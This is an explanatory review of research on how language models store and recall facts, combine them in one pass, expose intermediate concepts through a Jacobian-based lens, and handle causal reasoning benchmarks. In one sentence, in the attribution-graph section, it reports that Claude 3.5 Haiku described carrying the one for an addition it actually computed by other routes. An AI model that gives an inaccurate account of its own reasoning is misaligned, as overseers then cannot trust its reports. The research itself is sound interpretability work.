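An external score for an answer is the probability that the model generates it, or the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is right. An internal score comes from a linear probe trained on the model's activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probabilities of generating each answer ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs (K = 0.375), the "True" test did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

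On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

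The probe had an easier task than the model, since it only had to recognize the correct answer, while the model had to find it among all possible names. A system with a separate world model could have the same difficulty. The probe had also been trained on a separate set of about 2,000 questions with answers marked right or wrong, while the model's output had not. The gap between them is therefore not direct proof that generating answers interferes with using knowledge. Gemma and Llama also both keep knowledge and inference in the same weights, so sharing weights can't by itself explain why the gap was four times as large in one as in the other.

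Training a model's output on right and wrong answers helps it recall facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct short answers given without written reasoning, then tested them on facts that the training had not covered. Accuracy rose by a relative 27% or so. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 went from 30% to 46%. The original models could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts, so the training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to retrieve. It did not help on the hardest set, where the models had rarely been right before training. Part of the difficulty in retrieving stored facts therefore comes from the pre-training objective, which favours likely text over correct answers.

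Generating text one token at a time is another probable cause, because a model that has begun with "BMW" can't go back and write "Volvo" instead. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token. The first token reveals part of the answer, so some of these corrections may be guesses. But the models also continued a correct beginning more confidently than a comparable wrong one, which guessing would not explain.

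Larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the preceding passage from Wikipedia. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the share stored but not recalled grew. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Some of this difference comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as known only if the model answered all four questions about it, two of them reversed.

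When reasoning models wrote out their thoughts, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, even though none of these facts needed several steps of deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes that the extra tokens allow more computation and that writing down related facts can lead the model to the right one. However, false statements along the way make a wrong answer more likely. A single network can therefore search its own knowledge if it can generate text before answering.

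### Combining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models could combine facts they had learned separately. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both with and without written reasoning steps. For another 243 pairs, the training data included only the separate facts.

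On these 243 pairs, the models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote down the intermediate name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They had not learned a general method from the examples of combined questions in the training data.

One possible explanation is that a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. To answer in one pass, the network must identify Hay in one layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer, the network has already passed that layer and can't use the fact. This would be a disadvantage of merging knowledge with inference, because where a fact is stored would determine when the network could use it. A separate store that the network could consult twice would not have this problem.

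Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first fact of each pair into the early layers and the second into the middle layers. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the order in which the layers store the facts was not the only obstacle. They suspect that the network represents "Hay" differently when it produces the name as an answer than when it looks the name up. Writing the name down would solve this, because the network would then read it as input.

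Models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document, although they may just have learned to link Russ directly to Showing. More convincingly, Llama 3 could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from its original training. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it might correctly name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had combined the two facts whenever it could recall both.

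A network can store a fact and still fail at one simple step of reasoning about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a second part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks that could state everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy. After 25,000 training examples, these networks still couldn't say whether the birth month of someone not in those examples was even or odd unless they first wrote down the month. Adding examples with written steps did not improve the answers they gave without first writing the month.

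Later models are better at combining real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Few people are likely to have written down the answers to such questions, so the models probably didn't memorize them. Answering immediately, Claude Opus 4 got 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% and 34%. Ordinary end-to-end training can therefore teach a network to combine facts in one pass, but accuracy falls with each additional step.

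Of all these failures, the failure to combine facts points most clearly to architecture. Varied wording and hundreds of worked examples did not remove it, but letting the same network write down an intermediate answer largely did. But the limit seems to be on how much a network can do in one pass, and it can appear even when the network doesn't have to retrieve facts from its weights. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked them to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. There were three possible years, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated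 text. Supplying such a network with the correct facts from a separate world model would therefore not have been enough for it to combine them reliably.

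## What the inside of trained language models shows

Researchers examine a language model's activations while it processes a question to learn what the network represents at each stage and whether later stages use it. They do this because a wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Many of these searches start with a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recorded the activations of Llama 2 models as the models processed news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. A linear probe estimated each place's latitude as w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted on other places. Similar probes estimated longitudes and dates. The estimated positions formed a recognizable map of the world, although the models had been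 trained only to predict text.

The probes show that the activations contain information about location in a simple form, but not that the model uses it to decide, for example, which of two cities is further north. Fitting a probe searches for any combination of activations that tracks latitude, but doesn't test whether later layers respond to that combination. Interventions on the activations, such as the edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, do test this.

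Interventions can mislead too. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) considers a two-part network that answers the question "Where is the football?" One part stores who holds each object, and the other stores where each person is. The first part may send the holder's name for the second to look up, or send a finished answer for the second to repeat. Cutting the connection ruins the answer in both cases, so it doesn't show which one the network was doing.

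He and Wu therefore replace the message with one from another input, chosen so that each explanation predicts a different answer. In the original input, Bill is in the hospital and the football is in the room with Jeff. In the input that supplies the new message, the football is in the kitchen with Bill. If the network now answers "kitchen", the second part is only repeating what it receives. If it answers "hospital", the second part has looked up Bill in its own records.

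In a small language model built for the test, 97% of answers were of the "hospital" kind. Two other models differed only in their training data, yet one repeated answers and the other looked them up. Both had the same accuracy, and cutting the connection or making an ordinary swap had the same effect on each.

### Locating and editing single facts

Early work on interventions focused on single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They added noise to the representation of "Space Needle" until the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially effective at recovering the answer.

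Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains this kind of recall in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the network combines "Michael" and "Jordan" at the second name and uses the result to look up basketball, Chicago and other facts together, before it has processed the word "sport". Later layers select the fact that completes the sentence.

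Meng and colleagues treated one layer's weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key k. Their editing method, ROME, makes it return a new value v for the same key:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v. ROME chooses u so that the edit disturbs other keys as little as possible. The method could make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even when the question was reworded. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where this kind of tracing located a fact poorly predicted which layers were best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was originally stored in that layer.

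Edits also often failed to change implied facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. On MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark that tests such inferences, edited models could often state the new fact but not its consequences. One likely reason is that the network stores some of the consequences separately. If a lookup on "Eiffel Tower" retrieves both Paris and France, changing the city may not change the country.

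The order of the layers is another obstacle, as it may be whenever a network combines two facts. If a question describes the tower without naming it, the network may identify it only after the edited layer, too late to use the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, but only to about 32%. It also made the edits less specific and the text less natural.

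A third explanation is that fine-tuning stores new facts in a form that doesn't suit two-step questions. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), it stores a new fact as an answer to say, while the second step needs it as an entity to look up. When the researchers stored facts in the second form, models combined them more often than they combined facts they already knew. This supports Balesni and colleagues, who suspected such a mismatch in their own two-step tests. It also suggests that models fail to combine new facts partly because of how fine-tuning stores them, and that a single network can do better.

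Newer editing methods still make only gradual progress. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best previous method's score on multi-step questions, using Llama 3 8B. The new method achieves this partly by editing the other changed facts in the chain at the same time, so someone has to supply those facts.

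Models can also fail to use a new fact consistently when it is kept outside the weights. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) compared editing the weights with placing new facts in the prompt. Both methods usually changed the answer to a direct question, but did much worse on questions that required several steps. A separate store of knowledge would be easier to correct, but the system would still have to use the correction consistently.

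### Two routes to the same answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer in two steps. The researchers first trained a substitute for part of the network, made of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas". The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output for a single prompt.

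The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that promote saying the name of a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers checked the graph's account by experimenting on the original model. When they replaced its Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

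The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was doing real two-step reasoning and using a shortcut in parallel. Such a shortcut can speed up a familiar answer, but it could also preserve an outdated one after someone edits a fact used in the two-step reasoning. If Texas moved its capital, for example, editing that fact would leave the association between Dallas and Austin in place.

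The model also used parallel routes for addition. For 36 + 59, one route estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its reasoning can therefore differ from the computation that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples show that two-step recall can happen inside one forward pass, but not how often it does.

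### Finding the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied representations that many parts of a model can share, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for concepts that the model could put into words later, whether or not it was about to do so.

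At each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, h, that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. This table of sensitivities is called a Jacobian. They then averaged it over token positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t

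The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one context. If a prompt asks for a capital, strengthening "France" may make "Paris" more likely. Over many unrelated prompts, such effects largely cancel out, and the tendency to say "France" remains.

Finally, the researchers multiplied J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives each token a direction in the activations of layer ℓ. A strong activation along the "spider" direction means the model is ready to output "spider" if a suitable context comes up.

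Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from such small sets of directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, and its contents are meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. It holds fewer than 25 unrelated ideas at once, because several directions may represent one idea. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time.

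### Changing the intermediate step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without writing the word. Researchers using the J-lens found "spider" in the middle layers. They then swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant", so that strengths of 3 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.5 and 3, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

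Across 50 two-step questions, swaps of this kind put the expected new answer first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the direction for "ant" already contains some "6" and the swap just inserts the answer.

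Gurnee and colleagues also found the intermediate concepts by another method, averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the J-space from changing in response.

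For a longer chain of steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5. In an experiment on planning, Sonnet 4.5 was going to end a rhyming line with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" before the line began changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

If operations share concepts in the J-space, changing a concept there should affect every operation that uses it. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space on prompts that asked for the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They tested 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps per operation. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and a swap of double strength did so in 101 (53%).

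Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space, so the network may represent small numbers elsewhere, or in a form that doesn't match single words. The results show that several operations can use the same representation of a concept, but not that all knowledge about the concept depends on it.

### What the model can do without the J-space

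The researchers also tested which tasks need the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been present in the J-space for both tasks, so a probe that found it would not have revealed that the swap affected only one of them.

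Line breaks gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in the right places, but the J-space showed no sign of the character count. When asked for the count, the model represented the number there, and swapping that number for another changed the answer.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token across a range of layers. They spared words that the model was already likely to say next, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding an answer in a passage was almost unaffected.

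The difference between trivia and multiple-choice questions resembles the earlier finding that models can recognize facts they fail to recall. Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that the model then keeps intermediate results in the written text instead of the J-space.

### A workspace that nobody designed

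Bengio and Hu had complained that language models lack a workspace like the one global workspace theory describes in the brain. In that theory, many specialized processes run separately, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Bengio and others had proposed building such a bottleneck into neural networks. The Anthropic study found part of this organization in an ordinary language model. It was already there after pre-training, before the model had learned to act as an assistant.

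This weakens the argument that a workspace requires a special design. But the J-space holds only the concepts the model is currently using, while facts such as a spider having eight legs remain somewhere in the weights, so it isn't the separate world model that Bengio and Hu wanted. Someone can read or change an intermediate step in the J-space, but can't use the J-space to check everything the model has learned about spiders.

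Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They think the J-space appeared because it is useful for flexible planning, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may arrive at the same solution when they have to reuse intermediate results. They also note that, unlike the brain, a transformer has no loops within a single pass to sustain activity, and that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly, and Dehaene and Naccache initially found no proof of this in Claude. In a later experiment, blends of two country names stayed ambiguous in the early layers but settled on one country at around the layer where the J-space begins.

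The theory concerns consciousness, but the study leaves open whether Claude has experiences. Its relevant finding for knowledge and reasoning is that swapping one concept for another can change the conclusions Claude draws from that concept.

### How far the result extends

The J-lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extended the method to longer names in five models. Swaps made the expected answer more prominent in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues add that some readouts make no sense, that they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

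They also warn that the J-lens treats a state as an unordered collection of concepts. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts, but a model of the world has to represent who did what. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested this by intervening in the J-space and found no effect on how models assigned roles, though in two of the three models the interventions slightly shifted the models' statements about the roles. The relations between concepts may therefore be represented outside the J-space, or in a form that the lens can't detect.

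*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a state outside the J-space also determined how a model resolved conflicts between sources of information. Swapping the whole state reduced the model's acceptance rate from 0.467 to zero. Swapping only the J-space left the rate unchanged, while swapping everything else reproduced the full effect. So some of the reasoning that affects a model's answer happens outside the J-space.

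Attempts to repeat the main study on other models have had mixed results. Nanda and two colleagues say they replicated its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, including that swaps weakly affected what the model reported. But on two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so swapping an intermediate concept such as "France" may work only because it resembles the answer, "Paris". Their tests of poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, mainly because of the interventions on plans and intermediate steps.

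*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, reports that the lens also found "spiders" in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the lens predicted upcoming words worse than a simpler method in almost every layer of GPT-2. The replication did not test for unspoken intermediate steps, the main subject of the original study. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a comparable workspace.

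### Good outputs from fractured representations

A network can give the right outputs while its internal organization is poor. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture by computing the colour at every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The others learned to draw the same pictures, including a skull and a butterfly, through ordinary gradient-based training.

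The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures, but their hidden units did different things. In the bred skull network, units corresponded to meaningful parts and symmetries, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect one another.

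They suggest that large models have the same problem, and that it could harm generalization, creativity and further learning. If so, that would support Bengio and Hu's worry about overcomplicated implicit world models. The taxi networks, which predicted legal turns from an incoherent map, are consistent with this idea. But the picture networks are a special case. Each was trained to reproduce one image, so nothing in training favored a representation of the mouth that would also work for other faces. The Picbreeder networks also developed through many earlier pictures, while the others were trained on the final picture from the start.

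The evidence from large language models is indirect and mixed. A single swap from France to China can change the capital, the language and the continent together, so those operations share a representation, which they would not in a completely fractured network. But most of the 192 swaps at ordinary strength failed. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author but not the language of the continuation, so the model must represent the passage's language in at least two ways. That could be fracture, or a sensible division between a practised skill and flexible reasoning. Researchers could compare the network trained to draw the skull with a better organized one that drew the same picture, but they have no such counterpart for a large language model.

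## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Researchers have mostly tested causal reasoning in large language models by asking them questions and scoring the answers. A model can answer some questions from recall, such as whether smoking causes cancer, because many texts report the answer. Other questions require it to infer from measurements or correlations which variables affect which. Questions about interventions and counterfactuals, the upper two levels of Pearl's hierarchy, require it to calculate an answer from known causes and probabilities. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that a model can do the others.

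### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. Nothing besides severity affects both who gets treated and who recovers. Would treating everyone raise the recovery rate?

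For every 100 patients, the hospital's records would look like this:

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20 of 40 recover | 9 of 10 recover | 29 of 50 recover (58%) |
| Untreated | 3 of 10 recover | 32 of 40 recover | 35 of 50 recover (70%) |

Treated patients recover less often, so the treatment looks harmful. But it helps both groups, and treated patients do worse only because most of them were severely ill to begin with. To find the effect of an intervention, we apply the recovery rates to the hospital's actual mix of patients:

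P(recovery | do(treat everyone)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(treat no one)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Treating everyone instead of no one would therefore raise recovery from 55% to 70%. (Coincidentally, 70% is also the recovery rate among untreated patients in the records.) The question is designed to catch models that use observed recovery rates to answer a question about an intervention. Such a model would compare the 58% rate among treated patients with the 70% rate among untreated patients and wrongly conclude that the hospital should stop the treatment.

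We can answer some counterfactual questions with the same numbers. If the treated patients had gone untreated, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 40% of them would have recovered instead of 58%. For other counterfactual questions, we can only calculate a range. Suppose a severe patient took the treatment and recovered. Of 100 severe patients, 50 would recover with treatment and 30 without it, but we don't know how many patients belong to both groups. The probability that this patient would have recovered without treatment could therefore be anything from 0% to 60%.

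Many test questions do not contain a trap like the one in the hospital's records. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated questions about interventions and counterfactuals from random causal models, and found that a simpler calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy correctly answered 57.9% of them. For example, if the doctors had chosen whom to treat by tossing a coin, the observed difference would equal the effect of the treatment, and a model that confuses the two would still answer correctly.

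### From known causes to anonymous variables

Many early tests allowed models to rely on recall. In pairwise causal discovery, a model receives two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and decides which one causes the other. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published one of the best-known studies of this kind in 2023. The survey *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024) explains that traditional methods for the task use only measurements, whereas a language model can use the variables' names. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024) reports that GPT-4 outperformed some of the traditional methods on specific tasks.

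This comparison was uneven, because a language model could recall the answer from the names, while the other methods had to infer it. Zečević and colleagues were referring to this kind of recall when they called language models causal parrots. Such recall is still useful, since the 2024 survey describes work in eight domains in which researchers got better causal diagrams by combining a language model's causal knowledge with methods that analyse data.

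*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu et al., 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark designed to remove recall altogether. It has more than 200,000 items about two to six variables with names like A, B and C. Each item lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, states that there are no hidden variables, and gives a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim is true in every causal diagram that fits the list.

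Suppose A and B are independent of each other but both correlated with C. If real influences don't cancel out, the only diagram that fits has arrows from A to C and from B to C, just as rain and the water cart both wet the road. So "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three variables are correlated, but A and C become independent once B is known. A may cause B, which causes C; C may cause B, which causes A; or B may cause both A and C. "A directly causes B" is invalid because it is true in only one of these three diagrams.

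Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims that a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are right. Random guessing scored 20 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 29.

Fine-tuned models scored well on the original questions but much worse when the wording or variable names changed. The best model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, fell from 94.7 to 55.5 with the claims reworded, and to 67.9 with the alphabet reversed so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 after the same renaming. The rules of causal inference do not depend on which letters stand for the variables, so these models had learned patterns in the text of the questions.

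CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy with about 10,000 yes/no questions. A program chooses a causal diagram and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer, and uses templates to turn the problem into a short story like the one about the hospital. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reproduces the original scores of 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, where guessing would score 50%. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the steps of causal inference raised its accuracy to 83.4% on observational questions but only to 67.5% on questions about interventions.

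### Higher scores from reasoning models

Models trained to write out long reasoning did much better on both benchmarks. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on Corr2Cause with a prompt that named the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm. The algorithm links all correlated variables, removes the link between any two found to be independent, and then works out the direction of the remaining links. With all the steps in one prompt, o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6.

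The researchers then gave the models one stage at a time, using a small program to pass each result to the next prompt. This raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8 without additional training. o3-mini found the links and identified common effects almost perfectly, and made most of its mistakes in the later stages. It could therefore carry out a method of causal inference on anonymous variables, although the prompt supplied the method and the order of its steps.

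The newest models appear to have nearly solved CLadder. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's original program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% of them correctly and GPT-4 answered 71.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, reached 84.4% when answering directly and 93.5% with reasoning. GPT-5.5 with reasoning reached 94.7%.

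Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. The questions were new, but the program that generated them is public, and so are many copies of its earlier output. A model trained on that output may have learned patterns in it. For instance, a model can answer many questions about average treatment effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. If a version of the hospital question began with the recovery rates of severe patients, 50% with treatment and 30% without, a model could answer "yes" from those two numbers alone.

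To test how well a model could score by relying on such habits, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features such as question length, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without reasoning. Four open-weight language models that had probably never seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 16,000 of its questions, all four scored above 94%.

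The researchers also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal diagram and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when some or all of the probabilities were missing, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But on one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working".

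The deletions show that a model can answer many CLadder questions without the information a proper calculation needs, but it may use that information when it is available. Someone who knew only half the numbers in the hospital example might still guess correctly that the treatment helps.

The scores for individual types of question also fit poorly with the idea that the models mainly learned CLadder's shortcuts:

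| Type of CLadder question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| All types | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% | 94.7% |

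Collider bias questions, which involve two independent causes of the same effect, have the simplest shortcut. The answer is always "no" if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" if the question is whether it does not. The random forest always followed this rule, but GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't. On deterministic counterfactuals, which have no probabilities to compare, the random forest was no better than chance, while both reasoning models were right more than 93% of the time. The known shortcuts don't explain that result, though the reasoning models may have found subtler patterns that the random forest missed.

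### Invented names, new material and altered premises

Researchers use several controls to separate reasoning from recall, such as replacing familiar names. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) rewrote CLadder questions so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, but kept the diagram and the numbers the same. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell 7.6 points, from 61.8% to 54.2%, and that of nine larger open-weight models fell 6.7 points. Accuracy on purely observational questions hardly changed. The drop was greatest for topics on which most readers already have a causal opinion, such as vaccines. The models had therefore been using prior knowledge of the topic to answer questions that included all the necessary numbers.

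On two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, the larger models lost 29.6 and 18.0 points. These losses are harder to interpret than the CLadder results, because the names in CLadder don't affect the correct answer. CRASS and e-CARE ask about everyday causes and effects, so when the researchers replaced every noun, they removed some of the evidence needed to answer. For example, nobody can say what happens when X₁ falls on X₂ without knowing whether X₁ is a hammer or a feather.

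All the models in that experiment answered immediately. Recent models that reason first seem much less sensitive to names. In the tests by Clarke and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on the newly generated questions, 94.1% on a set with invented words, and 95.2% on a set with premises altered so that the causal relations contradict common sense. If it had relied on its beliefs about the topic, it should have done worse on the last set.

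Another control is to use material newer than a model's training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CausalProbe 2024, which has 6,922 questions based on news articles published after models such as LLaMA 2 were trained. These models are unlikely to have memorized the questions, but a new article may describe a familiar kind of cause, such as a drought that raises food prices. The control also doesn't work for later models if they were trained on the same articles.

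Generating new questions with a program avoids this problem, but CLadder shows that a model can learn how the program constructs questions even if it has never seen a particular question. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program secret, or at least always comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same data.

### The puzzle of CounterBench

Success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test with invented names. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about five to nine events with names like "Kelp" and "Ziklo". A typical question describes a chain in which each event causes the next, and the model has to say whether the last event would occur if the first had not. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing would score about 50%. When they answered directly, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%.

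Chen and colleagues then wrote a prompt that tells the model to extract the causal relations, work out what must have been true in the actual case, make the hypothetical change, follow its consequences, and check the result. With this prompt and some worked examples, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.8%. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

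Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% on CounterBench with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%. A random forest using only superficial features scored 79.1%. These results suggest that the reasoning models of 2026 don't reliably follow such steps without help.

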